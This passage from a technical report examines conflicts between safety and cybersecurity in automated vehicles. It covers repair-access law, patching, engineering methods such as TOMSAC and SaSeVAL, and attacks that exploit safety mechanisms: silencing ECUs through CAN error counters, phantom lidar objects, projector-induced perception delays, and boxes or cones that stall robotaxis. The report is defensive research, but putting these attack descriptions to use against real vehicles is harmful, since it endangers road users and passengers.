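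Under these rules, the windscreen workshop could calibrate the camera on the same day if it had insurance and a compatible tool. It might still need a continuous connection to the server, because the manufacturer can require one where the law regulates the calibration values or where data for the individual part must come from the server. A server failure could therefore leave the camera uncalibrated, although the regulation requires manufacturers to keep the server running except during maintenance and unforeseeable events.

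A manufacturer may also suspend access in response to a serious attack. It must keep the suspension as narrow as possible and notify the approval authority, which has 10 days to review the reasons. A suspension of that length could stop an attack on thousands of cars, but it could also keep workshops from finishing safety repairs, because the regulation does not require an exception for them.

The garage equipment association EGEA (2026) interprets the new rules as requiring manufacturers to give independent workshops the same access as their own dealers. Noerr expects further disputes over whether individual gateways stay within the limits. Some duties start later. From 23 December 2026, manufacturers must give toolmakers what they need to pair replacement parts with newer vehicle types, but they have until June 2028 for work that involves software updates.

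### The dispute over remote access in Massachusetts

A law that Massachusetts voters approved in 2020 goes further because it covers telematics, the mobile data connection between a car and its manufacturer. It requires an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that owners and independent workshops can use for repairs (quoted in Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*). The law also bars manufacturers from requiring their own authorisation for diagnostic access, but it permits a standard authorisation system run by an independent body. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued to block the law.

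In a June 2023 letter, the US road safety agency NHTSA sided with the manufacturers. It told them that federal safety law took precedence and warned that open remote access with the ability to send commands could let attackers manipulate steering, acceleration or braking, possibly in many vehicles at once. In August it wrote to the state that a manufacturer could comply by offering access over a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to be near each car, which rules out attacking a whole fleet over the internet.

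NHTSA's June letter also objected to how some manufacturers had avoided the law. Subaru and Kia had switched off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts, which closed the remote connection to both attackers and repairers but also removed functions such as an automatic call for help after a crash.

A federal judge dismissed the industry's challenge in February 2025. The judge read the state law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. The state's attorney general welcomed the freedom to choose a workshop, while the Alliance warned of "potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles" (WBUR, 2025). The Alliance appealed, and at a hearing on 3 February 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law and the court urged both sides to look for a technical solution, according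 to Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The attorney general declined mediation, partly because her office cannot change the law. The court had not ruled by 24 August.

Maine kept most of a similar law and gave manufacturers until September 2027 to provide the access platform. In May 2026, a congressional committee removed wireless access from a national repair bill, which would still require manufacturers to give independent workshops the same diagnostic information that dealers get.

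Wiens and colleagues want manufacturers to stop requiring gateways for regular repairs. That would have solved the windscreen workshop's problem, but an attacker could use the same commands as a regular repair. The European rules keep the gateway but limit the manufacturer's power over it. This seems a better compromise, as long as toolmakers and servers can keep up with demand.

### When a patch needs a safety check

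Security engineers want vehicles to receive a patch quickly, while safety engineers want to validate it first, with more thorough checks for more critical systems. Releasing the patch adds to the urgency, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find out what changed.

An allow list names the programs or devices that may connect to a system. According to *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, even updating this list counts as a software change that needs a safety impact assessment, but failing to update it can let an attacker in. The same problem affects the computers used to develop the software. Safety engineers prefer to leave them unchanged during a project, which gives attackers years to exploit a known weakness.

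#### Re-assessing only part of the vehicle

Repeating every test for every patch could take months, so engineers usually re-assess only what the patch affects:

1. They list the changed code and everything that uses it.
2. They trace which safety requirements depend on those parts.
3. They repeat the analyses and tests for those requirements.
4. They run a smaller set of tests on the whole vehicle to look for unexpected effects.

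Suppose the brake ECU has a flaw in the code that checks message authentication codes, and the patch adds another check. The team measures the worst-case running time again and confirms that the ECU still detects a missing object list within 100 milliseconds. The team does not need to re-verify the braking calculations if the patched code cannot overwrite their memory or use up their processor time.

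A safety argument for a single component holds only if other components do not interfere with it. Security flaws are often failures of this separation, which weakens the case for re-assessing only the components that an update changes. Partial re-assessment also works poorly for machine learning. Retraining a neural network to resist manipulated road signs can change how it responds to any image, so the team cannot test it only on road signs.

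Manufacturers can release a patch to a few vehicles first, but this reveals only common faults. If 1% of a fleet of one million cars receives the patch and each car drives 40 kilometres a day, the cars cover 2.8 million kilometres in a week. A fault that causes one crash every 10 million kilometres on average would have about a 76% chance of causing none in that week. The other 990,000 cars would still have the security weakness that the patch fixes.

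A manufacturer can sometimes protect vehicles by switching off the vulnerable connection until the patch is ready. This is easy to justify when it interrupts a music service, but a robotaxi may use the same modem to contact remote staff for help.

#### Keeping two versions

The second memory bank that Sabaliauskaite and colleagues suggested for keeping vehicles in service also makes updates safer. A failed download does not damage the running version, and if the new version fails to start, the vehicle can return to the old one.

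The second memory bank does not show that the new version is safe, and the patch protects the vehicle only after a restart. A robotaxi that runs around the clock has to leave service first, because an ECU cannot switch versions while it is steering. ECUs that exchange data must also switch together or not at all. If the lidar switches to a new message format but the brake ECU stays on its old version, the brake ECU may be unable to read the object list. The extra memory also adds to the cost of each ECU, and older ones may have no room for a second version.

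Returning to the old version also brings back the weakness that the patch fixed, and more memory cannot resolve this conflict. Manufacturers can block the old version with a counter in the ECU that only goes up, so that the ECU rejects any version with a lower number. But then the vehicle cannot go back if the patch turns out to be dangerous.

One compromise is to raise the counter only after a trial period, such as two weeks. During the trial, an attacker may be able to force a return to the vulnerable version. Afterwards, the vehicle can no longer return to an earlier version, so if a fault appears only in winter, the manufacturer may have to switch off automated driving until it has written and tested a fix.

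## Can an attacker trigger a vehicle's safety mechanisms on purpose?

An attacker may be able to trigger several safety mechanisms on purpose, including a return to older software. Attackers can make a healthy ECU disconnect itself from the network, make a car brake for a nonexistent obstacle, or make it stop and wait by leaving objects beside the road. The mechanism then works as intended, but its designers tuned it to the rate at which faults and hazards occur by chance, and an attacker chooses when and where the trigger appears.

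### Why chance rates mislead

According to Waymo, its robotaxis drove more than four million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week in February 2026. If a fleet that size made one needless emergency stop per million kilometres, it would make about six a week. Most of these stops would happen with no vehicle close behind, so perhaps one in 1,000 would lead to a rear-end collision. That would be about one collision every three years, which a safety team might accept.

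Now suppose an attacker can trigger a stop at will and does so every ten minutes for two hours each evening, adding 84 stops a week. By waiting until a lorry is close behind, the attacker might raise the chance of a collision to one in ten, which gives about eight collisions a week. These rates are invented, but they show how an attacker can add danger both by making needless stops more frequent, here 13 times as frequent, and by making each stop more dangerous, here 100 times as dangerous.

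Making the trigger less sensitive does not solve the problem. In a hypothetical system, the software scores how strongly each measurement suggests an obstacle, and brakes if the score passes a threshold. Scores average 0 for an empty road, 5.5 for a convincing phantom and 6 for a real obstacle, and in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Needless stop on an empty road | Real obstacle missed | Phantom causes a stop |
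|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% | 93% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% | 69% |
| 7.8 | Practically never | 96% | 1% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes accidental stops about 110 times rarer, but the phantom still triggers a stop more than two thirds of the time and the car misses seven times as many real obstacles. To make the phantom fail 99% of the time, the car would have to ignore nearly every real obstacle. A real system combines many measurements, which reduces the misses but also gives the phantom more chances to trigger a stop. Additional information that distinguishes a phantom from a real obstacle does help.

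### Error counters on the CAN bus

A broken ECU that keeps sending garbled messages could block a CAN bus for every other unit. To prevent this, CAN has each ECU count its own errors and turn off its transmitter if there are too many. *Silently Disabling ECUs and Enabling Blind Attacks on the CAN Bus* (2022) describes this protection as a vehicle safety mechanism.

The counter for sent messages rises by 8 when a message fails and falls by 1 when one succeeds. Above 127, the ECU enters a restricted mode, and above 255 it stops transmitting ("bus-off"). If a fraction *p* of the messages fails, the counter changes by an average of 8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 1 per message, so in the long run it rises only if more than one message in nine fails. When faults are accidental, this is a good way to distinguish faulty ECUs from healthy ones. Electrical noise that spoils one message in 1,000 leaves the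 counter near zero, while a broken transmitter that spoils every message goes bus-off after 32 failures.

In 2016 Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin showed that an attacker can use the counter to silence a healthy ECU. The counter rises when a message fails, regardless of which ECU caused the failure, so an attacker who controls one ECU can disturb another's messages until the victim disconnects itself. *Concealing CAN Message Sequences to Prevent Schedule-based Bus-off Attacks* (2023) explains that the attacking ECU also registers errors at first, but its counter falls again and it stays connected. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of CAN security, the original attack had to disturb about 20 of the victim's messages, while later variants need only one. For a message sent every 10 milliseconds, that cuts the time from about 0.2 seconds to almost nothing.

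Authentication codes do not prevent this, because the attacker does not need a receiver to accept a forged message. If the victim supplies wheel speeds or a list of obstacles, the brake ECU detects that the data has stopped and starts its own fallback. One safety mechanism then triggers another, and the car stops even though none of its parts had failed.

How long the outage lasts depends on the manufacturer. Many ECUs reconnect after a period of error-free traffic, but some stay off until the vehicle restarts. *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018) found real vehicles in which the units that handle the remote key did not recover, so drivers could not open or start the car with a working key. Automatic reconnection avoids this, but it lets a defective ECU back onto the bus, where it can disrupt brake messages again.

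Removing the error counters would expose the vehicle to the accidental faults they were designed to handle, so the proposed defences leave them in place. One defence stops ECUs from automatically resending failed messages, which slows some versions of the attack. A message lost to noise is then not replaced until the next one is due, which matters little for readings sent every 10 milliseconds. The survey also describes newer variants of the attack that do not depend on resending.

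Another defence hides when important messages are due, so that the attacker cannot target them. But less regular messages can make it harder for the safety team to verify worst-case delays. Putting the brakes and steering on a separate bus, behind a gateway, keeps a compromised modem or entertainment system from disturbing their messages. This costs more and does not help if the attacker already controls a unit on that bus.

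### Obstacles that do not exist

A false lidar obstacle can make a car brake hard when the road ahead is clear. Braking at 8 m/s² from 110 km/h stops it in 58 metres. A driver behind who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 46 metres to avoid a collision, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

Several research groups have made false objects appear in lidar data, but *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such studies rarely establish what the vehicle does in response. Some count any misclassified object as a success. In one experiment the paper describes, attackers altered sensor data inside Apollo 7.0, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software, and caused emergency braking and collisions. The attack worked even when Apollo combined lidar with a camera. However,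 it required malicious code inside the vehicle, so it is weak evidence of what someone at the roadside could do.

Some defences check for physical traces that a false object cannot reproduce, but Curran and colleagues found that few have been proven secure and that attackers tend to find a way around each new one.

False objects can also delay braking. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to fill a camera's view with patterns that the software had to examine as possible objects. This delayed perception by 2.5 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. In driving simulators, the attack led to collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of cases on average. *SlowPerception* assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the object detection software, which would be hard to obtain for a commercial vehicle.

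A vehicle can protect itself by rejecting sensor data older than, for example, 0.3 seconds and starting its fallback. That would prevent most of the collisions, but the attacker could then use the projector to trigger the fallback and stop the car.

### Two boxes beside the road

An attacker can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily without deceiving its sensors. Planning software uses the list of objects around the car to decide whether to drive on, change lane or stop. Developers tend to make it cautious because a single fatal crash can ruin a company. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for ordinary objects that make such software stop without good reason. They assumed that an attacker could use only boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, all within the traffic rules. They excluded a box in the middle of the lane because a car should stop for it.

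Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, works as follows:

1. The testers write a rule for a driving situation. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane, the car must keep driving.
2. The tool adds objects to a recorded scene and moves any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted place.
3. It runs the planning code and calculates how close the code came to ordering a stop.
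4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies them and tries again.

The third step makes the search efficient by distinguishing arrangements that almost worked from those that were far from working. The tool could not do this if it recorded only whether the car stopped. Without this guidance, the tool took 4.5 times as long on average to find a problem.

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and another open-source system, Autoware, starting from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of situation. They found nine vulnerabilities, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently, one kept it from changing lanes, and one caused an emergency stop. Their tool needed 46 seconds on average to find each one, whereas a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours. Sensor errors did not affect the results because the planning code received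 the exact position of every object.

In the simplest case, an attacker places two cardboard boxes beside a lane, one just outside each edge. Apollo 5.0 keeps 40 centimetres away from any stationary object, which leaves 1.9 metres of usable width in a narrow city lane of 2.7 metres. Apollo's standard car is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treats the gap as too narrow, even though the car would fit with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the car waits indefinitely.

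Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, so it reacted to boxes that were further away. In a simulation, its car stopped about ten metres before the boxes and had not moved half an hour later. Wan and colleagues then drove a real car with a lidar past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane in a car park. They fed the lidar recording to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. A person was driving, so the test confirms the software's decision but doesn't show how a self-driving car would have behaved afterwards.

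In another case, Apollo treated two bicycles parked near a four-way stop as traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them to leave. A car following closely behind could also keep Apollo from changing lanes, which would prevent it from reaching its destination.

Only one of the nine problems seems to be a programming error. The others come from cautious settings, and Wan and colleagues warn that relaxing these could endanger people. Choosing a margin therefore involves a conflict between safety and security, because a larger margin protects a cyclist who wobbles but also makes the car easier for an attacker to block.

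These versions of Apollo and Autoware are old, although Wan and colleagues confirmed that the problems in Apollo 5.0 remained in 6.0. Both systems follow hand-written rules, whereas many developers now use planners that learn from driving data. A learned planner has no fixed 40-centimetre rule to exploit, but engineers also find it harder to determine when it will stop. Events on the road are better evidence for current commercial vehicles.

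### Traffic cones on real roads

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped and did not move again until someone removed the cones. The method required no technical knowledge and caused no damage.

Three years later, a slightly different form of the tactic still worked. Waymo started its service in Denver in September 2026, and *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man there who has been pulling his car in front of robotaxis, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reported in December that police had counted about 30 egging incidents. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because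 it saw no damage, so he has faced little legal deterrent so far.

A robotaxi that ignored cones would be worse than one that a prankster can stop with them. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service after a car failed to recognise a police blockade and tried to drive past it (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Waymo then stopped using interstate highways nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Software that is quicker to drive on would have helped in Denver, where some of the company's cars obeyed a prankster's cones that same month, but it would have made matters worse in California.

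### Overloading remote assistance

One person with cones can stop only a few cars at a time. An attacker could stop many more by creating uncertain situations that cause all of them to request help from the same remote staff. A substation fire had this effect by accident during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Traffic lights started to fail around noon, and the cars handled the failures for hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and replies slowed down. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Since only 829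 vehicles were in the area, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably refers to stops, not vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". An attacker can cause such a failure without hacking into a car.

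Requests for remote assistance can quickly form a queue. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait almost six minutes. If all 3,000 cars each sent a request more often than every 21 minutes, the queue would keep growing. The assistants' real capacity is probably lower, since not all of them are free for such requests.

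Outsiders cannot check how close companies come to that limit. When Senator Ed Markey questioned seven developers, none disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo also initially withheld the number of vehicles that stalled in the blackout as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released its count of stops three weeks later.

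An attacker could also target the connection and leave the staff idle. The mass stop in Wuhan in March 2026 may show the effect. An ifeng article of July 2026, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk manoeuvre. This remains unconfirmed, and Baidu had still not published a cause when its service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily (2026). Whatever the cause in Wuhan, if a fleet stops whenever it loses its connection, anyone who can disrupt that connection has a way to block a city's roads.

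More staff would shorten the queue, but they would have little to do on ordinary days. Waymo has instead tried to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025). The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars request confirmation less often at dark junctions there, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert. But each skipped confirmation removes a human check at a junction without working lights.

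A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 goes further. It requires an automated vehicle to handle the situation with its onboard systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. This removes the attacker's easiest way to stop a whole fleet, but it also means that the car has to decide alone in situations where its designers wanted someone else to check its decision.

### Making the trigger harder to exploit

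Requiring a camera to confirm lidar detections defeats a phantom that appears only in the lidar data, but a real pedestrian in dark clothes may also appear only there. One compromise, similar to the cap on doubtful brake commands, is to brake gently on lidar data alone and fully once the camera confirms the detection. At 50 km/h, braking at only 2 m/s² for the first 0.3 seconds lengthens the stopping distance from 12 to 15 metres, so the car would hit a pedestrian 13 metres ahead at about 21 km/h. But a phantom then causes only mild braking, which the driver behind can easily match.

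A second sensor doesn't help against boxes, bicycles or cones, because these are real objects. The car needs a response between driving on normally and waiting forever. Wan and colleagues suggest a safety margin that shrinks as the car slows down. With a margin of 25 centimetres at walking pace, Apollo's car could pass between the two boxes. At 5 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops within about half a metre, compared with almost 7 metres at 30 km/h. A child who steps out from directly behind a box would still be in some danger, but the attacker would delay the car by a few seconds instead of blocking the road.

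The same approach is riskier with cones, since police and road workers use them to close roads. A car could look for other evidence of a closure, such as signs, barriers or flashing lights, before it creeps past a single cone. However, the first cone at an accident may well stand alone.

Designers may also want to limit how often the same trigger can work, but it is safer to let the car brake for every warning and limit the consequences. If a car ignored an obstacle warning after three false alarms in ten minutes, an attacker could cause those three with phantoms, and the car would then ignore a fourth warning that might be for a real person. Instead, after three unexplained stops, the car could reduce its speed, leave the area and go out of service, and the operator could send other cars around the place. The attacker could still keep robotaxis out of a street, which is a nuisance but injures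 nobody.

### Getting moving again

A ten-second stop rarely does much harm, but a car stopped for half an hour can block an ambulance. If the car restarts by itself once the obstacle is gone, an attacker has to stay at the scene to keep it stopped, and witnesses or the car's cameras can then identify them. But a car that restarts too readily may drive off with an undetected fault or while a passenger is getting out.

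If a remote assistant must approve every restart, stopped cars will queue again. It is reasonable to let a car restart without approval after it has stopped for an outside object and its own checks find no fault, but to require approval after a problem with the brakes or steering. An attacker who can imitate such a problem, for instance by forcing an ECU off the CAN bus, could still make the car wait for approval.

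Recovery is also harder when many cars have stopped together. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco blackout. Staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if their system shows each car as a separate case.

Much of the harm from a forced stop depends on where the car stops. Wan and colleagues say a stop would be especially serious on a motorway exit ramp or on the road outside a fire station. A manufacturer could mark such places on the car's map and program the car to drive past them before stopping, unless it would hit something or can no longer drive. Driving another 500 metres at 30 km/h takes a minute, which is acceptable if one of several cameras may be unreliable but not if the brakes are failing.

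If every car in a district heads for the same lay-by when it has to stop, an attacker who knows this can block the lay-by with a van or wait there to rob the passengers. Choosing at random among several suitable places makes this harder, but a car with failing brakes still has to take the nearest one.

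## How do teams find conflicts by comparing their requirements?

The researchers who blocked a simulated car with two cardboard boxes found the problem by testing finished software. A requirement is much easier to change before it is implemented, so in several methods the safety and security teams compare their results during development.

The teams can merge the HARA and the TARA into one analysis, or keep them separate and compare the results at planned synchronisation points. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which Kavallieratos and colleagues counted 68 methods for combining safety and security work. Of these, 37 keep the two processes separate and 31 merge them. Separate analyses let specialists use the techniques they know without retraining, but a conflict stays hidden until someone compares the two sets of results.

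### TOMSAC's seven synchronisation points

TOMSAC (Trade-Off Management between Safety And Cyber security) keeps the safety and security analyses separate and follows the phases of ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. The vehicle development team takes part alongside the safety and security teams. There are seven synchronisation points, the first three in the concept phase and the other four in product development.

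| Point | What the teams agree on | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles, responsibilities, regulations | A meeting |
| 2 | Goals, risk levels, how to treat each risk | Goals against assets, goals against goals |
| 3 | Requirements and measures | Measures against requirements |
| 4 | Detailed requirements and mechanisms for the system | The same comparison in more detail |
| 5 | Requirements for hardware and software | Requirements against components |
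| 6 | The detailed design | A joint review |
| 7 | Requirements for production, operation and scrapping | Requirements against later activities |

At the second point, the teams first mark which goals protect which assets. If an asset has no mark, both analyses missed something. The teams then fill in two tables, one showing how each security goal affects each safety goal and the other showing the reverse. An O means that one goal contributes to the other, and an X means that they conflict. The teams need both tables because an effect may run in only one direction. For example, keeping the object list unaltered helps the vehicle brake in time, but braking in time doesn't protect the list.

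Goals are often too general to reveal a conflict. "The object list reaches the braking function unaltered" and "the vehicle brakes in time" support each other until somebody decides what the vehicle should do with a list that fails its check. Such conflicts first become visible at the third point, where the teams compare concrete measures with requirements in four tables:

| | Safety measures | Security measures |
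|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Safety team fills in | Safety team fills in, using the security team's list |
| Security requirements | Security team fills in, using the safety team's list | Security team fills in |

Each team therefore judges how the other's measures affect its own requirements. It marks an O where a measure contributes to a requirement (reinforcement), a C where the measure is a condition for meeting it (conditional dependency), and an X where the measure may violate it (antagonism). If the teams have data on how well a measure works, they can replace the O with a number. The teams then meet to discuss the results and look for alternatives wherever there is an X.

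The security team's table can reveal safety fallbacks that attackers can trigger. If the safety measure is "stop when the object list is missing" and the security requirement is "an attacker cannot stop the vehicle remotely", the cell for that pair gets an X.

TOMSAC uses 10 tables in the concept phase and 16 in product development. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues built an Excel tool that generates them.

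### How CRAF helps the teams know what to look for

An empty table doesn't help an engineer work out how a password might endanger somebody, so TOMSAC uses the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework (CRAF), which Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.

CRAF links each security property of data to the safety properties that may suffer if the data loses it. For example, a loss of integrity can affect accuracy, completeness and the order of the data, while a loss of availability can affect timeliness and priority. Engineers use the links in three steps:

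1. The team that wants to change the design writes down the risk, its decision and the data property involved.
2. The other team looks up the linked properties and reports any conflict.
3. Both teams compare alternatives.

Asplund and colleagues give an example from a ship. Security engineers found that anyone on board could switch the engines to a mode that temporarily improved efficiency but made the engines less reliable in the long run. They proposed requiring a user name and password, with a lockout after repeated failures. The safety engineers objected that the crew might need this mode in an emergency, when people under stress mistype passwords. The teams compared three options (no protection, a password, or a lock on the room's door) and chose the door lock. The lock leaves no record of who changed the mode, but the security engineers accepted that risk.

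In a second example, the safety engineers proposed replacing cables with a wireless link because the cables could weaken a fuel tank. CRAF showed a possible loss of confidentiality, but the security engineers accepted the change because the link was encrypted.

In TOMSAC, each team has a CRAF table for checking the other team's measures, and both share another for comparing alternatives. CRAF is used only to find conflicts, so TOMSAC needs its own tables to record where measures help or depend on each other.

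The links come largely from expert judgement and, according to Asplund and colleagues, still need validation. The entry for authentication lists six safety properties, including integrity and lifetime, but not availability or timeliness. An engineer who followed it literally might never ask whether authentication could delay or block a vehicle's brake message. In the ship example, the engineers found the password problem through "integrity", which they took to include difficulty in setting data to its true value.

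Asplund and colleagues also estimate how much teams save by comparing requirements early. In one ordinary project, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those interacted with safety in unexpected ways. Since rework can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work, they suggest a saving of 20%. That figure is 0.16 × 0.05 × 25, which is correct only if CRAF catches every such interaction and each one would otherwise have cost the maximum to fix. The more useful result is that 8 in every 1,000 requirements had an unexpected interaction, few enough that a team could overlook them.

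### The platooning case study

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues applied TOMSAC to a platoon, using a HARA from a European research project and their own threat analysis, and entered the main findings into the Excel tool. Besides the conflicts over encryption delay and software updates, they describe a conflict between security checks, which can delay or lose messages, and the constant radio contact that a platoon needs. They suggest sending safety-critical data immediately and applying more thorough security to the rest. But the leader's speed instructions are safety-critical, so they might get the weakest protection even though an attacker has most reason to forge them.

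The case study shows that the tables can hold the results of a realistic HARA and TARA, but it is much weaker evidence that they help teams find conflicts. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues call their printed tables "indicative", and they do not report how long the work took, how many conflicts the tables revealed or how many they missed. Engineers already knew that encryption adds delay, so finding that conflict is a weak test of the tables. A better test would give several teams the same HARA and TARA, give only some of them the tables, and count the conflicts each team found.

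### A worked table for the braking chain

Suppose the lidar sends its object list to a driving computer, which sends brake requests to the brake ECU. The safety team has three requirements, and the security team has proposed three measures. At the third synchronisation point, the safety team might fill in its table like this:

| Safety requirement | Receivers discard messages that fail authentication | A gateway separates the braking network from the modem | Only an authenticated tool can change the lidar's calibration |
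|---|---|---|---|
| The driving computer detects a corrupted, late or missing list within 100 milliseconds | O: a wrong code reveals a corrupted list | Blank: a timeout catches a missing list with or without a gateway | Blank: a misaligned lidar still sends intact lists on time |
| A brake request is never lost | X: noise can spoil the code of a genuine request, which the brake ECU then discards | O: a hacked modem cannot crowd out requests by flooding the network | Blank: calibration affects whether the computer requests braking, not whether the request arrives |
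| The vehicle does not brake hard without cause | O: an attacker without the key cannot forge a request | O: a hacked modem cannot send requests to the brake ECU | C: anyone who can shift the lidar can make a parked car appear to be in the vehicle's path |

Some of these marks depend on the design. The O in the top left assumes that the driving computer can check messages as fast as they arrive. If it cannot, a backlog builds up, and the cell should contain an X. The gateway gets an O for brake requests only because the driving computer and the brake ECU are on the same side of it. If the requests had to pass through the gateway, a fault there could block them.

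Each measure on the shared list should also include its response to a failure. The conflict is visible because the column says what receivers do when a check fails. If the security team had written only "message authentication code", a safety engineer might have thought of forged requests and put an O in the cell that now has an X.

The table also can't show a conflict with a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a workshop without a certificate may be unable to calibrate a sensor after a repair, but the calibration column has no X. If the safety team adds the requirement "after a repair, the lidar is calibrated before the vehicle relies on it", the new cell gets an X.

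The three requirements currently contain one clear conflict for the teams to discuss at their meeting. The brake ECU discards a message that fails authentication, but a brake request must never be lost.

### Checking what a change does to the requirements

In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) also start from a separate HARA and TARA, in their case for a braking system. They look for security features that compromise a safety requirement and for sets of requirements that no system could meet all at once. Their co-author Christina Kolb also worked on the definitions based on the burning building.

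Arnaboldi and colleagues build on research into feature interaction, in which two functions work well alone but interfere with each other in the same product. For example, cruise control may act to maintain a car's speed while stability control acts to reduce it. They extend the idea from features to requirements and classify the interactions using a small amount of logic. They also consider whether a requirement still holds after the system changes.

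In the braking chain, for example, the requirement that a brake request is never lost may no longer hold once the security team adds authentication. This question is also useful years later, when a patch changes one measure and the team wants to know which requirements to recheck. Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest that their classification can help even teams that don't use formal methods, but they illustrate it with an example and do not measure the benefit.

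### Deriving attacks from safety goals

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) compares the security analysis (TARA) with the safety analysis (HARA) to plan tests. Security experts pick the damage scenarios in the TARA that seem relevant to safety, and check them with safety experts against the hazardous events in the HARA. If a damage scenario matches a hazardous event, the security team can use the driving situations the safety team has already worked out. If it has no match, the harm comes only from malicious attacks and is outside the HARA.

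The method then has four steps:

1. The team builds a library of threats and links each one to types of attack, such as forged messages or flooding.
2. It takes the safety goals from the HARA.
3. For each combination of safety goal and attack type, it describes possible attacks, the situation in which each one starts, the expected defence, and what counts as success or failure.
4. Once the vehicle's interfaces exist, engineers turn the descriptions into tests.

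As a second check, the team goes through each unused threat in the library and either adds an attack for it or explains why the threat does not apply.

Wolschke and colleagues tried the first three steps on two examples. In one, a roadside unit warns an automated vehicle of road works so that the driver can take over. The HARA contained 29 ratings and led to six safety goals, from which the researchers derived 23 attack descriptions. In one of these, an attacker floods the vehicle with messages as it approaches the site. Authentication alone would not stop this attack, because the attacker has valid credentials. The attack succeeds if the warning service shuts down and fails if the vehicle identifies the unwanted sender and changes frequency.

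The other example was a smartphone app that opens a car. The analysis identified 27 attacks that could affect safety and two that affected only privacy. The safety goals include keeping the vehicle closed, rated ASIL D, and making sure it can be opened, rated ASIL A. These goals can conflict, but SaSeVAL compares goals with attacks, not with each other. For instance, a timestamp could stop an attacker from replaying an old command to open the car, but it could also make the car reject its owner's phone if the clocks differ. The method has no step for recording that conflict.

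A test can still expose a conflict that the tables missed. In the braking chain, a tester could corrupt the authentication codes of genuine brake requests while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and count the attack as successful if the car does not brake in time. But teams can't run the test until they have something to test, and by then changing the design costs more.

### Too many cells

The table for the braking chain has nine cells, one for each pair of a safety requirement and a security measure. With 200 safety requirements and 150 security measures, it would have 30,000. If the reverse comparison is equally large and each cell takes one minute, the two tables take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. In *Morse*, Millet, Day and Joyce (2018) describe similarly rapid growth in the combinations of features in modern cars, whose electronics come from many suppliers.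 They use expert knowledge, written as abstract requirements, to limit this growth.

Comparing only requirements and measures that apply to the same ECU saves a lot of work. If both lists divide evenly among ten ECUs, 3,000 cells remain. But the team will miss the conflict between "a brake request is never lost" and the discard rule if it assigns the first to the driving computer, which sends the request, and the second to the brake ECU. Grouping by message would put both in the same group.

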